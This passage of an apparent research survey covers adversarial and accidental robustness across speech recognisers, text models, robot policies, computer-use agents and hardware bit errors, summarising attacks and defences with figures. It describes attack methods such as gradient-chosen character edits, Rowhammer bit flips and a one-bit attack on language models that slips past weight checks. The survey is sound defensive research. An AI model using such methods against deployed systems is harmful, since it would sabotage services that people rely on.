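- Test the adapted network regularly on a few stored signs with known labels, in similar weather. Return to the original copy if accuracy drops or one label becomes unusually common.

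Resetting after every input gives the strongest protection against gradual poisoning and suits methods that adapt to one image at a time. In *TAPT*'s tests on ImageNet, resetting the prompt after every image gave 49.9% accuracy under attack, resetting after every 32 images gave 51.6%, and never resetting gave 0.5%. *TAPT* recommends resetting after every image because the small gain from waiting is not worth the risk of poisoning.

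## Speech, text, robots and faulty hardware

Almost all the evidence so far comes from image classifiers. In speech recognition, training on attacks also reduces the damage from background noise. Training a network with random errors in its stored weights gives real protection against errors chosen by an attacker. The evidence on text is mixed. Two leading 2026 studies of robots and software agents each tested only one kind of failure.

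### Speech recognition

Many organisations take a public speech recogniser, such as Whisper, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own recordings. They keep the result private, but an attacker can still make adversarial recordings on the public original and use them on the private version. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, measured the damage from such transfer attacks and developed a defence. They used the word error rate:

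WER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of wrong, missing and extra words in the transcript, and N is the number of words spoken. Extra words can push the rate above 100%.

The attacks had at most about 1/500 of the speech's energy. Across four recognisers and three languages, they raised the average word error rate of ordinarily fine-tuned models from 16.4% to 92.6%. Standard adversarial training reduced the rate under attack to 42.8%, and TransferBreaker reduced it to 27.8%. On clean recordings, the error rate was 20.3% with standard adversarial training and 18.9% with TransferBreaker.

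Unlike standard adversarial training, TransferBreaker makes about half of its training attacks on the fixed public model, as a real attacker would, and the rest with gradients from both the public and private models. It also keeps the private model's internal values for an attacked recording close to the public model's values for the clean one. The protection is only partial, because an attacker who knows the method can train a similar model on other recordings and make the attacks on that model instead. This raised the error rate to between 37% and 49% on Polish and Portuguese.

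Nafez and colleagues then tested Polish recordings with two accidental corruptions: babble from other voices and the compression used in mobile phone calls. The table gives word error rates in percent.

| Recogniser | Training | Clean | Babble | Phone compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-Medium | Ordinary | 9.6 | 12.9 | 17.8 |
| | TransferBreaker | 12.0 | 13.2 | 15.6 |
| Wav2Vec2 | Ordinary | 12.2 | 22.6 | 29.1 |
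| | TransferBreaker | 16.8 | 20.7 | 25.1 |
| MMS-1B | Ordinary | 8.9 | 15.6 | 20.1 |
| | TransferBreaker | 10.7 | 14.1 | 17.2 |

Babble noise raised the error rate by 1.2 to 3.9 percentage points with TransferBreaker and by 3.3 to 10.4 points with ordinary fine-tuning. Whisper-Medium, however, still made slightly more errors in babble with TransferBreaker (13.2%) than with ordinary fine-tuning (12.9%), because the TransferBreaker version started from a higher error rate on clean speech.

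The extra errors on clean recordings matter for the other recognisers too. If every recording is either clean or full of babble, the defended Wav2Vec2 makes fewer errors overall than the undefended one only when more than about 70% of recordings contain babble. The study also doesn't compare TransferBreaker with training on ordinary background noise, which might work better. TransferBreaker is therefore worth using against attacks, with some resistance to noise as an added benefit.

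As with images, attacks do far more harm than accidental noise of the same strength. The babble had about 16 times as much energy as the attacks, yet the three ordinary recognisers had error rates of 13% to 23% in babble and 84% to 87% under attack.

### Why norms and gradients fit text badly

A letter cannot change by a small amount as a pixel can, so researchers often measure changes to text by the Levenshtein distance. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) defines this as the number of character replacements, insertions or deletions needed to turn one text into another.

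A small edit can change the meaning of a text. Replacing one letter turns the German "Nacht" (night) into "nackt" (naked), which a translation system should translate differently. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, avoided this problem by allowing an edit only if the new word was not in the vocabulary.

Gradients are awkward for a similar reason. A network that reads characters can represent each one as a list of zeros with a single 1, whose position identifies the character. The gradient describes tiny changes to these numbers, but an attacker can only swap whole characters. Ebrahimi and colleagues use it to estimate the effect of replacing character a with character b:

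change in loss ≈ ∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a

If the gradient entries are 0.9 for b and 0.2 for a, the estimated rise in the loss is 0.7. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the true changes, which is good enough to pick out promising edits, but they are much less reliable than estimates for a small step on an image.

One experiment compared random character edits with edits chosen using the gradient, making them throughout sentences in French, German and Czech that were then translated into English. The translations were scored with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, so a higher score is better. Random replacements gave scores of 6.1 to 7.0, and chosen ones gave 4.3 to 4.5. When neighbouring letters were swapped in German, random swaps did slightly more damage than chosen ones. All these scores are very low, so the experiment mostly shows that changing nearly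 every word ruins a translation. Knowing the gradient helped much more when the attacker wanted a particular error, such as removing one word and leaving the rest of the translation intact.

### Defences against typing errors

Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues (2025), in *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists*, tested one defence on both accidental and chosen changes. They asked a language model the same mathematics question up to 25 times and took the most common answer. They tested six models on four sets of questions with three kinds of change:

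- random punctuation marks, at three levels of intensity
- real spelling mistakes from Wikipedia's edit history
- typing errors chosen to mislead a model, aimed at the important words.

Averaged over all conditions, voting among 25 answers raised accuracy to 77.4%, from 65.8% with a single answer, and most of the gain came from the first five answers. But voting also helped with clean questions, so the gap between clean and altered questions remained. On the hardest questions, adding votes hardly reduced the share of correct answers that the alterations turned wrong. Voting removes mistakes that vary from one answer to the next, but all 25 answers come from the same misspelt question, so a mistake that the misspelling causes in most of them remains.

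The real spelling mistakes did the most harm, lowering accuracy by about eight points. The chosen errors did only slightly more harm than the lightest punctuation. This does not show that accidents are more dangerous than attacks, because the chosen errors came from a ready-made benchmark and were not designed against these six models or against the vote.

A spelling corrector is the closest equivalent of purification for text. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (2019) puts a network in front of the classifier to predict each intended word from the whole misspelt sentence. The paper found that a low average error rate was not enough to protect the classifier, because an attacker needs only a few edits that the corrector handles badly. The number of different outputs that small edits can produce therefore also matters.

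Training on typing errors, like training on image noise, gives protection that depends on the kind used in training. *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (2017) describes this weakness and found that training on a mix of several kinds of error made translation more robust.

Certificates also work for text if the random change suits it. *CERT-ED* (2024) describes randomised smoothing that deletes each token (a word or part of a word) with a fixed probability and combines the predictions on many shortened copies. If that probability is 90% and an attacker replaces one token, 90% of the copies lose that token and are unaffected, so at most 10% of the votes can change. A label with 65% of the votes keeps its majority. With two replaced tokens, up to 19% of the votes can change, so its majority is no longer guaranteed. *AdaptDel* (2025) also uses only deletions to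 certify against insertions and substitutions.

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, limit how much each character edit can change the network's output, as Lipschitz image networks do for pixel changes. On news articles, they certified 38.80% accuracy for any one-character edit and 13.93% for any two. These figures are low, but the guarantee covers accidents as well as attacks, because a text with one mistyped letter is one edit away from the original.

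### Reusing a defence across robot tasks

Some robots now use a vision-language-action policy, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. A printed pattern in view of the camera can make such a robot fail. Adversarial training helps, but engineers usually have to repeat it for every new task.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, tested whether they could reuse robustness learned on one set of tasks for others. They trained a policy against attacks on the first set and subtracted its image encoder's weights before this training from those after it. They added the difference to the encoder of a policy for other tasks. To combine two such differences, they averaged them and scaled the result up to the originals' average length, because averaging differences that point in different directions gives a shorter one.

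The next table gives the percentage of simulated tasks completed with both cameras under attack. The fixed attack targets the original policy, and the adaptive attack targets the defended one.

| Defence | Goal tasks, fixed | Goal tasks, adaptive | Long tasks, fixed | Long tasks, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 22.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| From one other set of tasks | 87.2 | 72.6 | 68.6 | 34.6 |
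| From two other sets, combined | 95.4 | 81.2 | 79.4 | 46.6 |
| Trained on the task itself | 96.2 | 85.4 | 85.2 | 43.8 |

On a real robot arm, printed patterns cut the average success rate from 68.0% to 20.3%, and the combined defence raised it to 45.8%.

The reused defence worked only against the kinds of attack covered in the original training. With one version of the defence, another robot policy completed 59.2% of the Goal tasks under the attack used in training, but only 2.0% under an attack that diverts the network's attention. With a version built from broader training, the policy completed 72.4% and 71.8%, respectively.

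Zhang and colleagues varied object positions, camera angle and sensing conditions in their physical trials, but they did not measure accidental corruption and report no separate results for blur, bad light or a dirty lens. They reused the defence across tasks, which gives no evidence that it would also help in fog.

### Software agents in a disturbed environment

*AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied accidental failures of computer-use agents, which operate a desktop by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. It added nine disturbances to 369 tasks. Some, such as pop-ups or a new screen resolution, change what the agent sees. Others, such as an accidental click, interfere while it works. The rest, such as a lost network connection, break the environment from the start.

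The best existing agent in the study, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, completed 24.2% of the undisturbed tasks. Its published average of 18.7% includes these clean runs, and its average over the nine disturbances alone is 18.1%. Pop-ups, changed resolution and login requests each cut its success rate to between 10% and 12%, while marks and subtitles on the screen did little harm. The other agents included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are far behind the best models of December 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to current agents.

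Sun and colleagues trained UI-TARS in disturbed environments and added a second model, the onlooker, which checks the starting conditions and records every change on the screen. This raised success to 27.8% on undisturbed tasks and 22.3% across the disturbances. Most of the gain was therefore a general improvement, except on pop-ups and login requests, which had gains of 11.2 and 9.7 points. The onlooker can request a reset of a faulty environment, which is sensible but different from completing the task despite the fault.

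The study defines robustness differently from work on images. Corruption robustness is the average success rate over a set of disturbances, much like corruption accuracy, but a disturbance can change what the agent should do. An agent that loses its network connection, for example, should report the fault instead of continuing to click, whereas fog doesn't change the correct label for a stop sign.

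Sun and colleagues use "adversarial robustness" in a sense further from its usual meaning, for an agent's willingness to carry out risky tasks, such as illegal acts or leaking private data, in an undisturbed environment. They set no norm bound and do not search for the worst small change, so a good score would not show that the agent can withstand an altered screenshot. An agent too weak to finish any task could also look safe by this measure. The study did not test the agent's defence against attackers.

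### Random and chosen errors in stored weights

A network can also fail because its weights change in memory. Cosmic rays or low voltage can flip bits by accident. An attacker can flip them with Rowhammer, a technique that reads certain memory rows so often that bits in neighbouring rows change.

Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, flipped single bits in 19 image networks. Every network had at least one weight in which flipping one bit removed more than 90% of the network's accuracy. In most networks, 40% to 50% of the weights had a bit whose flip removed more than 10%. A single flip can do this much damage because the usual 32-bit format stores a number as a fraction multiplied by a power of two. For example, the weight 0.15625 is stored as 1.25 × 2⁻³. Flipping a low bit of the fraction changes the weight by less than 0.00001, but flipping the highest bit of the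 exponent turns it into 1.25 × 2¹²⁵, a number with 38 digits.

Earlier work cited by Hong and colleagues found that random errors in 2,600 of 2.5 million weights reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by less than 5%. That result is unlikely to hold for every number format. If half the weights have one dangerous bit among 32, about one random flip in 64 will hit such a bit, and 2,600 flips will hit around 40. Storing weights with lower precision removes the enormous jumps in value that a single flip can cause. On MNIST, it reduced the share of vulnerable weights from about 50% to 1–2%.

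*Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2021) combines 8-bit weights with two further defences. Clipping keeps every weight within a narrow range, which limits the damage from one flipped bit and makes the network rely on more of its weights. Random bit error training flips bits at random during training and minimises the loss both with and without the errors. *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (2020) compares this method to data augmentation applied to the weights instead of the inputs.

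They also adapted PGD to search for the most harmful flips and trained another network on those. The table gives CIFAR-10 error rates in percent.

| Training | No flips | 160 chosen flips | 320 chosen flips | 640 chosen flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights only | 4.89 | 91.18 | 91.18 | 91.18 |
| Clipping | 5.34 | 20.48 | 60.76 | 83.93 |
| Clipping and random errors | 5.42 | 14.66 | 33.86 | 80.36 |
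| Clipping and chosen errors | 5.54 | 15.20 | 26.22 | 77.43 |

Training on random bit errors almost halved the error rate when an attacker chose 320 bits to flip, whereas training on image noise gives almost no protection against standard attacks. Stutz and colleagues attribute the difference to scale, since training flipped 2% of the bits (about 880,000) and the attacker could flip at most 640. The attacker could also reach only a few hundred of the 44 million bits, while an L-infinity attacker can change every pixel of an image.

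Training on random errors in the weights does not always help. On small ImageNet pictures, it did slightly worse than clipping alone against 80 bit flips chosen by an attacker and better against 160, and every version had failed by 240. It also gave no protection against bit errors in the input image.

This training could also save power in a car's sign recogniser. Stutz and colleagues cut energy use by about 20% by running the memory at a lower voltage, while losing less than 0.8 points of accuracy.

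### Bit errors in language models

An attacker can severely damage a large language model's performance by flipping very few chosen bits in its weights. *SBFA* (2025) describes an attack that brings a model close to random guessing with one bit flip, while keeping the altered weight within the normal range for its layer. A check for extreme weights would therefore miss it.

In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested the same defences against random and chosen bit flips. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, and counted anything above 100 as failure. Eight undefended models failed after 2 to 18 chosen flips. In a separate test on four models, random flips in 0.03% of the bits (up to almost 16 million flips) caused failure in 0.1% to 3.4% of trials.

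The worst failures came from errors in weights that multiply unusually large internal values. In one small model, a single internal value reached about 6 while its neighbours stayed within 0.2, so the same weight error did at least 30 times as much damage there. Liu and Chen's defence rotates the internal values x and the weights W together:

xW = (xQ)(QᵀW)

Q is an orthogonal matrix, so the result is unchanged apart from rounding. The rotation spreads the large value across many positions. For example, a value of 6 spread evenly over 1,024 positions becomes about 0.19 in each.

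With this defence, none of the 4,000 trials with random flips caused a failure. Six of the eight models survived 100 deliberately chosen flips, and the other two failed after 79 and 99. A similar rotation designed only to make models smaller did equally well against random flips and nearly as well against chosen ones on most models. The tests covered only the main weight matrices, so an attacker might still succeed by changing the scale factors that convert the stored integers back into weights.

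RADAR, a defence designed for bit-flip attacks, made random errors much more harmful. It checks groups of 512 weights and suppresses any group that looks corrupted. At the tested error rate, about 70% of groups contain at least one flipped bit, so RADAR disables much of the network. It failed in every trial with random errors. Adversarial training, another defence against attackers, can likewise make networks perform worse in fog.

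### What carries over from images

Adversarial training carries over to more of these settings than any other defense. It requires only a loss, a set of allowed changes and a method for searching them, and researchers have found such methods for sound, characters, camera patterns and stored bits. Ebrahimi and colleagues' version for text took only three times as long as ordinary training. Smoothing also carries over if the random change suits the data, such as random deletion for text.

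The principle of augmentation applies to other kinds of data, but the alterations must be redesigned for each. CutMix and the rotations in AugMix have no direct equivalent for sentences or stored weights. JPEG compression and diffusion models trained on photographs are also specific to images, and Yin and colleagues' explanation, which is based on image frequencies, does not apply to spelling mistakes.

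Standard tests need changes too. Nafez and colleagues could use only two of AutoAttack's four attacks on speech, because the other two need a fixed list of labels or a boundary between them, and a transcript has neither. Robust accuracy on images therefore can't be compared directly with the error rate on attacked speech, even when both papers report using AutoAttack.
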